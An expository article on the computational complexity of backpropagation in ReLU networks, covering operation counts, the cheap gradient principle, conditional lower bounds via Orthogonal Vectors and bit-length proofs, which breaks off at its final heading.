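# Backpropagation in ReLU networks: what its polynomial running time guarantees and what it leaves open about reaching good minima

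## Networks, gradients and three different goals

Backpropagation is an algorithm used in training artificial neural networks. Given a network, its current weights (the adjustable numbers) and a set of training examples, it computes how the total error on the examples would change if each weight changed slightly. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the data. A training run repeats this computation many times, changing the weights a little after each repetition, with the aim of reaching a low error. For networks built from the activation function ReLU, the polynomial bound limits how long each repetition takes but does not guarantee that the run will end with a low error.

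### The network and its training loss

A feedforward network passes numbers through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and an adjustable bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the sum. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation max(0, t), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has two straight pieces that meet at a kink at t = 0, where ReLU has no derivative.

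Some bend in the activation is necessary. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, notes that layers of purely straight-line functions collapse into a single straight-line function, however many layers there are. The weights also add up quickly: a network with three inputs, hidden layers of four and five units and one output already has 47, biases included. (A bias is the same thing as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so "the weights" can cover both.)

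Write Wₖ for the matrix of weights leading into layer k, and leave the biases aside. A network with m layers then computes its output f(x) from an input x by the rule

z₀ = x, hₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁, zₖ = ReLU(hₖ) for k < m, f(x) = hₘ.

Training starts from a fixed, finite list of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where yᵢ is the output that the network ought to produce on xᵢ. The training loss measures the total error on that list. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the method widely known, used half the sum of squared errors:

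L(w) = ½ Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖².

Other measures of error are common, especially for classification. In each case the examples stay fixed during training, so the loss is a function of the weights w alone.

### Gradient descent and backpropagation

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats:

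new w = w − η ∇L(w),

where η is the step size. A common variant, stochastic gradient descent, uses one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, in place of the full list.

Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute every partial derivative in two passes through the network. Estimating the gradient by nudging one weight at a time and recomputing the loss would take a separate evaluation for every weight. Ye adds that this estimate is poor when the nudge is large and suffers badly from rounding error when it is small. The survey *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019) sets out the two passes layer by layer. For one example (x, y) and half the squared error, they are as follows.

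1. The forward pass computes h₁, z₁, h₂, z₂ and so on up to the output, and stores them.
2. The backward pass starts from the error at the output, eₘ = f(x) − y, and works back through the layers by eₖ = Dₖ Wₖ₊₁ᵀ eₖ₊₁. Here Dₖ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation at each entry of hₖ.
3. The partial derivatives for the weights in Wₖ are the entries of eₖ zₖ₋₁ᵀ.

Adding the results over all the examples gives the gradient of the training loss. Backpropagation saves work by reusing matrix products that the layers' derivatives share. Computing each layer's derivatives separately would repeat these products, and the number of matrix multiplications would grow with the square of the number of layers. For ReLU, the slopes in Dₖ are 1 for units with a positive sum and 0 for units with a negative sum, so the error signal passes unchanged through active units and stops at inactive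 ones.

Backpropagation computes the gradient but doesn't change the weights. Gradient descent, or some refinement of it, uses the gradient to change them. The terminology has blurred this distinction from the start. Rumelhart and colleagues used "back-propagation" for the whole learning procedure, including the weight changes, and Sun remarks that people still use the word that way, although strictly it refers only to computing the partial derivatives. The strict sense is better for discussing running time, because "backpropagation runs in polynomial time" is a theorem about computing one gradient. In the loose sense, the same sentence would make a much stronger claim about training as a whole.

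A small example from the 1986 paper shows how much the two senses differ. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetric about its middle. In each sweep, they accumulated the gradient over all 64 possible inputs and then changed the weights. The network needed 1,425 sweeps to learn the task. One could not predict that number, or whether training would succeed at all, from a bound on the running time of one sweep.

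### Polynomial time, and two ways of counting it

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the size of its input. Doubling the input size multiplies this bound by a fixed factor, whereas adding a few units of input can double the work of an exponential-time algorithm.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. To fit these classes, training is restated as the question of whether a given network has weights whose training loss on a given dataset is at most a threshold γ. Proposed weights can be checked by running the network on each example and adding up the errors, which takes polynomial time if the weights do not take too many digits to write down. Finding such weights may be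 harder. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved this.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. So unless P = NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. For neural networks, it matters that NP-hardness describes only the worst case over all inputs, so many inputs, perhaps all the ones that anybody cares about, may still be easy. It also matters that NP-hardness doesn't imply that the best algorithm takes exponential time, because a running time can grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

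What counts as a step depends on the model of computation. In the real-number model, each addition, multiplication or comparison of exact real numbers counts as one step, however many digits the numbers have. In the bit model, numbers are finite strings of bits, and longer strings take more steps to process. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) defines the bit model for network training in the standard way. Every weight and data value is a fraction, written as two whole numbers in binary. The input size is the total number of bits, and the running time is the number of bit operations.

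The two counts can differ greatly. Starting with 3 and squaring repeatedly, thirty times in all, takes thirty operations in the real-number model. The final number has about 1.7 billion binary digits, so in the bit model writing it down takes that many steps. A deep network whose activation is t² can perform this computation, one squaring per layer, so a small number of arithmetic operations does not by itself guarantee a short running time on a digital machine. ReLU does no squaring, and its gradient takes little computation by either count, though the two facts need separate proofs.

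The models also differ in which solutions they allow. The real-number model allows weights such as √2 that cannot be written as fractions. Doron-Arad and Mossel require fractional weights whose total length is polynomial in the size of the problem. Hardware fits neither model exactly, since it stores numbers in fixed-length formats and rounds after each operation. Doron-Arad and Mossel therefore describe their model as intermediate, closer to practice than exact real numbers but still some distance from it.

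### Computing a gradient, reaching a stationary point, reaching a global minimum

Computing a gradient is a task with a definite answer wherever the loss is differentiable. Its input includes the weights, and its output is one number per weight.

Reaching a stationary point is a goal for a whole run of gradient descent. Away from kinks, a stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero; at kinks, there are several generalisations of that condition. Every local minimum where the loss is differentiable is stationary, but a stationary point need not be a local minimum. The textbook example, which Ye also uses, is the function x³, which has zero slope at x = 0 but takes lower values to the left of that point and higher values to the right. Local maxima and saddle points also have zero gradient.

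The statement that gradient descent "converges" can mean several things. A typical classical theorem guarantees that every limit point of the run is stationary. As Sun points out, the run could still have several limit points, or none because the weights grow without bound. Convergence of the loss is easy to guarantee, because a loss that keeps falling and cannot go below zero must settle at some value, but this does not determine what that value is.

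Reaching a global minimum means finding weights that give the lowest training loss the network can attain. For a convex function, one whose graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them, this goal is the same as the previous one, because every stationary point is a global minimum. Ye writes that the optimisation problems of deep learning are almost always non-convex. Non-convex problems can have bad local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss but better weights exist elsewhere. Finding the lowest training loss of a ReLU network is NP-hard in the worst case.

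Speed matters for all of these goals. The time a run takes is the number of steps multiplied by the time each step takes. A polynomial bound on the time to compute one gradient therefore gives a polynomial bound on training time only if the number of steps is also polynomial. Sun treats the speed of convergence as a separate issue from whether the run converges and how good the final loss is.

Rumelhart and colleagues, whose 1986 paper made backpropagation famous, wrote that the most obvious drawback of their procedure was that gradient descent might miss the global minimum. They also reported that their networks very rarely got stuck in local minima much worse than the global one, and that they had met the problem only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They based this on experience with the small networks of the time and had no theorem to support it.

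Accuracy on new data is a separate goal, because a network can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on examples it wasn't trained on. Sun divides the error on unseen data into parts due to what the network can represent, how well it was optimised, and how well the result generalises to new cases. Only the optimisation part concerns the minimum of the training loss.

### A network with one weight

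A single weight is enough to separate the three goals. Let the network be f(x) = ReLU(wx), which amounts to one hidden unit with no bias and an output weight that stays at 1. Let the training examples be (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The training loss is

L(w) = ½ (ReLU(w) − 1)² + ½ (ReLU(−w) − 2)².

No weight fits both examples. The output at x = 1 is positive only if w is positive, and the output at x = −1 is positive only if w is negative. Each side of zero therefore gives up on one example:

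- For w > 0 the network outputs 0 on the second example, which adds a constant 2 to the loss. So L(w) = ½ (w − 1)² + 2, with gradient w − 1. The lowest point on this side is w = 1, where the loss is 2.
- For w < 0 the network outputs 0 on the first example, which adds a constant 0.5. So L(w) = ½ (w + 2)² + 0.5, with gradient w + 2. The lowest point on this side is w = −2, where the loss is 0.5.

At w = 0 both formulas give 2.5. The global minimum is w = −2, and w = 1 is a bad local minimum with four times the loss.

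At w = 0.5, the forward pass on the first example gives the output 0.5, so the error is −0.5. The unit is active and its slope is 1, so backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope and the input to get a gradient contribution of −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5. On the second example the sum is −0.5, so the output is 0 and the error is −2, but the slope is 0 and so is the contribution. The total gradient is −0.5, which agrees with w − 1. With step size 0.5, the next weight is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

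The table follows gradient descent from w = 0.5 and from w = −0.5 with this step size.

| Steps taken | Weight, from 0.5 | Loss | Weight, from −0.5 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.125 | −0.5 | 1.625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.031 | −1.25 | 0.781 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 2.008 | −1.625 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 2.002 | −1.8125 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 2.000 | −1.9985 | 0.500 |

Each step halves the run's distance to the minimum on its side of zero, so neither run crosses zero. Both converge quickly to a stationary point, but only the run from −0.5 approaches the global minimum.

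When the run starts from w = 0, both sums are exactly 0, where ReLU has no defined slope, so software has to assign one. The usual choice is 0, which *Convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent* (2021), a mathematical analysis of ReLU training, also uses. Both errors, −1 and −2, are then multiplied by 0, so backpropagation returns 0 and the weight never moves. But the loss falls in both directions from w = 0, so the run is stuck at a local maximum.

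Away from the kink, every gradient in these runs is exact and takes a handful of operations to compute. The difference between a final loss of 2 and one of 0.5 comes entirely from the sign of the starting weight. A larger step size can change the outcome. From w = 3 with step size 1.8, the first step lands at −0.6, on the other side of the kink, and the run then converges to −2. But the step crosses the kink by luck. The gradient at w = 3 contains no information about the better minimum, because the second example contributes nothing to that gradient.

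Random starting weights do not remove the difficulty either. In the symmetry experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. With a starting weight drawn the same way and a step size of 0.5, this one-weight network would end at the bad local minimum half the time.

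## Proofs that count arithmetic operations

In the real-number model, we bound the running time of backpropagation by counting operations. This count is convenient to express in terms of connections. A connection links a unit or input to a unit in the next layer and has one weight. We write |E| for the number of connections, including biases.

### One gradient, step by step

For each example, the two passes of backpropagation use each connection three times. For a connection from unit i to unit j, let zᵢ be the output of unit i, hⱼ the sum that enters the activation of unit j, and eⱼ the error term of unit j, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to hⱼ.

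1. The forward pass multiplies zᵢ by the connection's weight and adds the product to hⱼ.
2. The backward pass multiplies eⱼ by the same weight and adds the product to the error passed back to unit i.
3. The backward pass also multiplies eⱼ by zᵢ and adds the product to a running total for the weight.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the chain rule. A weight on the connection from i to j affects the loss only through hⱼ, and a small increase δ in the weight raises hⱼ by zᵢδ. The sum hᵢ affects the loss only through the units that unit i feeds, so its error term can be computed from theirs.

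Each step takes one multiplication and one addition, so there are about six operations per connection per example. Applying ReLU, looking up slopes and computing the output errors add a few operations per unit, and there are no more units than connections because every unit has at least one incoming connection. The total for n examples is therefore at most a constant times n|E|, where |E| is the number of connections.

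The same count explains a common rule of thumb that a forward and a backward pass together take about as much computation as three forward passes. In a fully connected layer with a inputs and b outputs, the weight matrix W has ab entries, so the forward pass computes Wz with ab multiplications. The backward pass uses another ab to compute Wᵀe, which carries the error terms back, and another ab to compute ezᵀ, which gives the weight derivatives, bringing the total to 3ab.

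The first layer takes a little less arithmetic because backpropagation doesn't need error terms for the raw inputs. The network with layers of 3, 4, 5 and 1 has 37 connections, excluding biases. The forward pass takes 37 multiplications, the weight derivatives take another 37, and carrying the error terms back through the second and third weight matrices takes 25. The total is 99 multiplications, about 2.7 times as many as the forward pass alone.

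### The cheap gradient principle

A small constant factor of this kind holds far beyond layered networks. In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved that for every rational function, meaning one built from the four arithmetic operations, computing the derivatives takes at most 5 times as many operations as computing the function, however many variables it has. This is called the cheap gradient principle. Seppo Linnainmaa had described the underlying method, the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, in his 1970 master's thesis, without reference to neural networks.

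The 1983 theorem does not cover ReLU, because ReLU is not a rational function. *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that does. It models a computation as a program, a list of elementary operations that each take their inputs from earlier results. The training loss of a ReLU network is such a program, with the weights as inputs and the training data as constants. If every elementary operation counts equally, backpropagation takes at most 5 times as many operations as the program itself. At kinks, backpropagation returns an element of a conservative gradient, a generalisation of the gradient that has its own complications.

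The proof looks at one operation at a time. Suppose an operation has r inputs. Backpropagation has to compute its value and its r partial derivatives. On the way back it spends one multiplication and one addition on each input, to pass the error on and add it to that input's running total. Dividing all this by the cost of the operation alone gives a factor for that operation. The cost of backpropagation and the cost of the program are both sums over the same list of operations, so the factor for the whole program cannot exceed the largest factor for any one of them:

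cost of backpropagation = Σ (value and derivativesᵢ + 2rᵢ) ≤ (largest factor) × Σ costᵢ.

The last column of the table gives the factors that Bolte and colleagues published, and the columns before it break each factor down.

| Operation | Inputs | Value and derivatives | Way back | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or multiplying two variables | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Adding or multiplying by a constant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
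| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The derivatives of a product are its two factors, which the program already has, so they require no extra operations. For ReLU, one comparison with zero determines both the value and the slope. Even if the slope were counted separately, ReLU's factor would be 4, still below the maximum. The kink therefore doesn't raise the bound, which addition and multiplication already set.

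The factor of 5 is consistent with the rule of three forward passes. Each connection contributes one multiplication and one addition to the forward pass. With backpropagation included, the multiplication takes 5 operations, as in the table. The addition takes only 1, because its derivatives both equal 1 and the error passes back unchanged. The total is 6 operations, three times the 2 in the forward pass. The theorem allows 5 operations for the addition too, which makes it simpler and more general but looser for networks.

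Counting every operation as one step is crude, since an exponential takes longer than an addition on real hardware. Bolte and colleagues show that the constant 5 still holds if smooth nonlinear operations count as more than one step, and also if the sign test in ReLU counts as any other non-negative number of steps. The constant also holds for absolute values and for max-pooling, an operation that keeps the largest of several numbers. None of these results accounts for how many digits the numbers have, which needs a separate proof.

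### Slower methods, and the price in memory

Finite differences estimate the gradient by changing one weight at a time. For the network with 47 weights, this takes 48 evaluations of the loss, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three. With a million weights, finite differences take a million and one evaluations.

Forward mode is exact, but its operation count also grows with the number of weights. It goes through the program once, from inputs to output, and computes each intermediate value's derivatives with respect to all p inputs, which here are the weights. Each elementary operation therefore has to update p numbers. Bolte and colleagues put the worst-case factor at 3p + 5, which is 146 for the small network. Backpropagation avoids this growth because the loss is a single number, so it needs only one derivative per intermediate value, that of the loss with respect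 to that value.

Not every kind of derivative of a ReLU program is known to be fast to compute. For a smooth function, one gradient yields the slopes in any p directions with p further dot products. This shortcut fails at a kink. Bolte and colleagues construct a ReLU program with p inputs for which computing p directional slopes takes at least about p^(ω−2) times as many operations as running the program. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest number for which two p × p matrices can be multiplied in roughly p^ω operations. Its value is unknown, but it is at least 2, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives the current upper bound as 9/4. If ω is 2, this obstacle more or less vanishes; otherwise the overhead grows with p.

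Backpropagation needs more memory than computing the network's output alone. A program that computes only the output can discard each layer's values once the next layer is complete. The backward pass uses those values again in reverse order, so the program has to store one number per unit for each example in progress. It doesn't need to store the slopes separately, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 exactly when its stored output is positive. Examples processed one after another can reuse the same memory, but processing a batch in parallel multiplies the memory needed by the batch size. If memory runs short, the program can store the values of only some layers and recompute the others during the backward pass. This adds at most one more forward pass, so the total work can rise from the equivalent of about three forward passes to about four.

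### Whether a gradient over the whole dataset could cost less

The count of n|E| describes a method that treats the examples separately. In theory, sharing work between examples could lower the count for wide layers. If the n examples form the columns of a matrix, the three matrix-vector products for a layer become three products of two matrices, which fast matrix multiplication can compute with fewer multiplications. When the number of examples and the layer's two widths all equal N, the ordinary method takes about N³ multiplications for each product, while a method with an exponent of 9/4 would take about N^2.25. Practical gains are much smaller. Bolte and colleagues cite an exponent of about 2.77 for the best usable methods on matrices with up to a million rows.

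This trick gains little when the network has few inputs. Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) studied that case in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*, using a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of u ReLU units and one output, where d grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of training examples, n. The standard method takes about n·u·d operations, and nothing known at the time ruled out an algorithm taking far fewer, about (n + u) log n. They proved that, under a hypothesis discussed below, computing the gradient over all n examples takes (nu)^(1−o(1)) time, so no algorithm achieves (nu)^0.99 or any other fixed saving in the exponent. The theorem applies to two standard classification losses, the hinge loss and the logistic loss. It concerns the worst case and the full dataset, so it does not apply to stochastic gradient descent.

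The proof is short. It starts from the Orthogonal Vectors problem: given two lists of vectors of zeros and ones, decide whether some vector a from the first list and some vector b from the second are orthogonal, meaning that they never have a 1 in the same position. Use the first list as the training examples, and build one hidden unit for each b, with the output

max(0, 1 − 2a·b).

The dot product a·b is a whole number. If it is 0, the unit outputs 1, and otherwise the unit outputs 0. If all the output weights are zero and every example is labeled +1, the network outputs 0 on every example, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is the same constant each time (−1 for the hinge loss). The derivative with respect to each output weight is that constant times the number of examples orthogonal to the corresponding b.

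For instance, let the examples be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let the second list be (0, 1) and (1, 0). Only the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) is orthogonal, and under the hinge loss the gradient for the two output weights is (−1, 0). The sum of the gradient's entries always determines the number of orthogonal pairs, so a fast algorithm for computing the gradient would also solve Orthogonal Vectors quickly. Kinks do not affect this, since 1 − 2a·b is never zero.

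Backurs and colleagues relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) for the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with at most k terms each. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT with N variables in 2^((1−ε)N) time. In October 2026, new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH. The theorem of Backurs and colleagues is still a valid implication, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives any reason to believe the bound. As Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the consequences of a failed hypothesis may still be true. The upper bounds on backpropagation never depended on SETH.

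In this case the bound also follows from another assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, because the reduction starts from Orthogonal Vectors rather than k-SAT. As formulated in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2017), it states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem for n vectors of length c log n in n^(2−ε) time. This version covers the vector lengths in the gradient theorem. Cutting one of the lists into shorter pieces extends the conjecture to lists of unequal length, and therefore the bound to networks with far fewer units than examples.

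The new SAT algorithms do not refute the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, because the reduction goes only from SAT to Orthogonal Vectors. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, describes the standard construction. It splits the N variables into two halves and makes one vector for each assignment to a half, which gives two lists of about 2^(N/2) vectors. Each clause supplies one coordinate, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two vectors, one from each list, are then orthogonal exactly when their half-assignments together satisfy every clause. A fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would therefore give a fast one for SAT, but the construction does not show the converse. Lecture notes from EPFL's *Fine-Grained and Parameterized Complexity* (2021) had already called lower bounds based on Orthogonal Vectors more believable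 than those based on SETH for this reason.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (Chukhin, 2026), written after the refutations, describes the conjecture as still open. The best known algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) time for vectors of length c log n, and the exponent approaches 2 as c grows.

There is still reason for some caution about the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors, because algebraic algorithms also disproved several neighbouring hypotheses within a few weeks. Fischer refuted one of these, the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which had given separate support for the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors with somewhat longer vectors. Chukhin proves a nearly quadratic lower bound for Orthogonal Vectors without any assumption, but only for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers. Such circuits need exponentially many gates just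 to tell whether the number of ones in their input is odd. The bound is therefore little evidence about the power of algebraic methods, which disproved the other hypotheses.

Two other assumptions would give slightly weaker versions of the gradient bound. One is SETH's counterpart for formulas with clauses of any length, which is still open according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The other is a recent hypothesis about a special family of "self-referential" formulas, from which Zhou derives hardness for Orthogonal Vectors. Both reductions split the variables into halves and use one coordinate per clause, so they produce vectors longer than c log n. In Zhou's version the length is a fixed power of log n, and the gradient bound would apply to networks with that many inputs. This is a small loss, since most networks in use have far more than log n inputs.

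## Proofs that count bits

A proof that backpropagation runs in polynomial time in the bit model must bound both the number of operations and the length of the numbers. The length has a polynomial bound for one gradient of a ReLU network, but not for networks whose activation is a polynomial, such as t². Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that even a single binary digit of a gradient in these polynomial networks can be extremely hard to compute.

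### Few operations, very long numbers

Each squaring roughly doubles the number of digits, as in the earlier example of squaring 3 thirty times, and gradients grow in the same way. Suppose a chain of k units has activation t², with first weight w and all other weights 1. On the input 1, the chain outputs w^(2^k), and the derivative of the output with respect to w is 2^k · w^(2^k − 1). Backpropagation computes this derivative with a few operations per unit, but for w = 3 each extra unit roughly doubles the number of digits in the derivative.

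A very long number can still be easy to handle. Squaring 2 thirty times also gives an enormous number, but in binary it is a 1 followed by 2^30 zeros, and a program can keep track of it by storing the number of zeros. Doron-Arad and Mossel call this kind of growth benign. Numbers produced by mixing additions, subtractions and multiplications can be hard to handle, because their digits may not follow any pattern that a program could exploit.

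Complexity theorists study the general case with straight-line programs. A straight-line program starts from the number 1 and builds a list of integers, each of which is the sum, difference or product of two earlier entries. For example, the list 1, 2, 3, 9, 81, 79 takes five operations: 1 + 1, 2 + 1, 3 × 3, 9 × 9 and 81 − 2. The instructions can be short even when the last integer is far too long to write out. Two questions about that integer matter here:

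- PosSLP asks whether it is positive.
- BitSLP asks whether a chosen binary digit of it is 1. The input gives the position of the digit in binary, so the digit may lie exponentially far along.

In the real-number model PosSLP is trivial, since a machine can run the program and compare the result with zero. On a digital computer the obvious shortcuts fail. Keeping only the last hundred digits at every step gives the last hundred digits of the result, but no digit in the middle. Keeping only the first hundred usually gives the sign, but if the program subtracts two huge numbers that agree in their first hundred digits, the result has no reliable digits.

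PosSLP measures the gap between the two models of computation exactly. A real-number machine without built-in constants can solve in polynomial time exactly those yes-or-no problems about bit strings that a digital computer could solve in polynomial time if it were given the answers to PosSLP questions. Bürgisser and Jindal (2023) recount this theorem in *On the Hardness of PosSLP*.

### How hard the two questions are

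The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. The corresponding NP problem is to decide whether any assignment does. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether any solution exists. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P.

BitSLP is #P-hard, a result that Bläser, Dörfler and Jindal (2024), in *PosSLP and Sum of Squares*, credit to Allender and colleagues. A fast algorithm for BitSLP would therefore prove P = NP, and more besides, which is strong evidence that there is none. (P versus NP itself was still open in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).)

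The evidence that PosSLP is hard is weaker. Bläser and his co-authors knew of no unconditional hardness result for it. Bürgisser and Jindal gave the first conditional one, which depends on a conjecture about the radical of a polynomial. The radical keeps only one copy of each repeated factor, so the radical of (x − 1)²(x + 2) is (x − 1)(x + 2). The conjecture is that whenever a straight-line program computes a polynomial, a program at most polynomially longer computes its radical, and a randomised algorithm can find that program quickly. If this is true, a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, and few researchers believe such algorithms exist.

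The proof starts from a logical formula with at most one satisfying assignment. A known randomised method reduces the general case to this one. The proof converts the formula into a short program for a polynomial that is never negative and has real roots exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The graph only touches the axis at these roots, as x² does at 0, so the polynomial's sign cannot be used to detect them. The radical has the same roots, but its graph crosses the axis at each of them. The algorithm picks a random point between −1 and 1 and compares the radical's sign there with its sign at 1, finding each sign by solving an instance of PosSLP. The signs always agree if the formula is unsatisfiable and differ with at least some fixed probability if it is satisfiable, so repeating the test a few times makes an error unlikely.

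### Hiding a program inside a gradient

To transfer this hardness to neural networks, Doron-Arad and Mossel build a network that carries out a given straight-line program. Weighted sums take care of additions and subtractions. Multiplication needs the activation, and for t² it follows from the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

Three squaring units receive x + y, x and y, and the next unit adds their outputs with weights ½, −½ and −½ to get the product xy. For x = 3 and y = 5, this gives (64 − 9 − 25)/2 = 15. The networks also contain some linear units, which pass their sums on unchanged. The size of the network is proportional to the length of the program.

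Any other polynomial of degree 2 or more works too, because some combination of shifted copies of it equals t². For the cubic activation t³ the combination is

t² = −(11/18) t³ + (t + 1)³ − ½ (t + 2)³ + (1/9) (t + 3)³.

In general, for a polynomial σ of degree μ, the μ + 1 shifted copies σ(t), σ(t + 1), …, σ(t + μ) are linearly independent, so their linear combinations include every polynomial of degree up to μ. Once t² is available, the identity for xy applies as before. Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that the construction fails for powers such as √t and 1/t.

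It remains to make the program's result appear in a gradient. Let p be that result, so that the network outputs p on the input 1. Add one more connection at the end, with weight w, so that the output becomes wp. With the single training example (1, −1) and half the squared error, the loss and its derivative are

L = ½ (wp + 1)², ∂L/∂w = (wp + 1) p.

At w = 0, the derivative is exactly p. The loss there is ½ for every p, so it is trivial to compute, but one entry of its gradient can have billions of unpredictable digits.

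Finding a chosen binary digit of a gradient entry is therefore #P-hard for these networks. Finding the sign of an entry, which determines whether gradient descent raises or lowers the weight, is as hard as PosSLP. If the radical conjecture holds and NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms, then no such algorithm finds the sign. In the real-number model, finding the sign takes only polynomially many operations.

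The difficulty remains even when the values in the network are small. Doron-Arad and Mossel rewrite any program to start from 2^(−m) instead of 1, where m is the number of operations, so that every intermediate value lies between −1 and 1. The result is the original integer times a tiny power of two, which keeps the same sign and shifts the binary digits to the right. The proof constructs worst cases, and Doron-Arad and Mossel do not suggest that gradients are typically this hard to compute.

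### One exact ReLU gradient

For piecewise-linear activations, Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that one full step of gradient descent, with the gradient computed exactly, takes polynomial time in the bit model. They add that the result may already have been known for some activations. The input consists of the network, its weights, the step size and the training examples, and has N bits in total. Backpropagation performs at most a constant times n|E| operations, and neither n nor |E| exceeds N. So it is enough to show that no number in the computation has more than polynomially many bits.

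The published proof has a gap here. It uses the rule that a sum is at most one bit longer than its longer term, which holds for whole numbers but not for fractions. Counting numerator and denominator together, 1/3 takes 3 bits and 1/5 takes 4, but their sum, 8/15, takes 8. Adding fractions with different denominators can multiply the denominators, so the sum can be about as long as both fractions together. If this happened at every unit, the length might double from layer to layer, as it does with squaring.

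We can close the gap by writing all the input numbers over a common denominator. Let D be the product of all the denominators in the input. A product of whole numbers has no more bits than its factors have in total, so D has at most N bits. Every weight, bias and data value is then a whole number divided by D.

In the forward pass, the outputs of layer k are whole numbers divided by D^(k+1). This is true of the inputs, which count as layer 0. If it is true of layer k − 1, then multiplying an output of that layer by a weight gives

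(whole number / D) × (whole number / D^k) = whole number / D^(k+1).

Multiplying the top and bottom of each bias by D^k gives it the same denominator. Adding fractions with the same denominator doesn't change that denominator, and neither does ReLU, which either keeps the fraction or replaces it with 0.

In the backward pass of a network with m layers, take half the squared error as the loss. The output error f(x) − y is a whole number divided by D^(m+1). Each layer on the way back multiplies the error by one more weight, while the slopes are only 0 or 1, so the errors at layer k have the denominator D^(2m+1−k). The derivative for a weight into layer k is such an error times an output of layer k − 1, whose denominator is D^k. The exponents add up to

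(2m + 1 − k) + k = 2m + 1,

which is the same for every layer. All the weight derivatives therefore share the denominator D^(2m+1), and summing over the examples does not change it.

The numerators stay short as well. No weight or data value exceeds 2^N in size, and no unit adds more than N terms. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest value by at most N · 2^N, which adds at most N + log₂ N bits. The extra factor of D adds up to N more bits to the numerator. Numerators grow at the same rate per layer in the backward pass, and summing over n examples then adds about log₂ n bits.

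Every number thus has at most a constant times mN bits, a bound that grows linearly with the depth of the network. Schoolbook multiplication of two such numbers takes about (mN)² bit operations, and the computation needs at most about N² multiplications and additions. Since m is at most N, the total is at most a constant times N⁶, which is polynomial, though the exponent is much larger than necessary.

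The same bookkeeping shows the problem with using t² as the activation. If the outputs of one layer have denominator D^a, the sums entering the next layer have denominator D^(a+1), and squaring them gives D^(2a+2). Starting from 1, the exponent grows to 4, 10 and 22 over the first three layers. After 30 layers it is about 3.2 billion, compared with 31 for ReLU.

The proof needs only a small change for other piecewise-linear activations. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope such as 1/100 instead of setting them to zero, so the denominator of the slope goes into D and each layer contributes one more power of D. The proof also covers recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly to a sequence, if the number of repetitions is polynomial. The loss must have a derivative that is a fraction and takes polynomial time to compute, as is the case for squared error and the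 hinge loss. The proof does not cover the logistic loss, because its derivative involves an exponential and is irrational at every fraction except zero, so no program can write it exactly as a fraction.

The same argument, applied only to the forward pass, shows that a computer can check the loss of proposed weights in polynomial time. This is the easier half of the proof that training in the bit model is NP-complete.

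### Many exact steps

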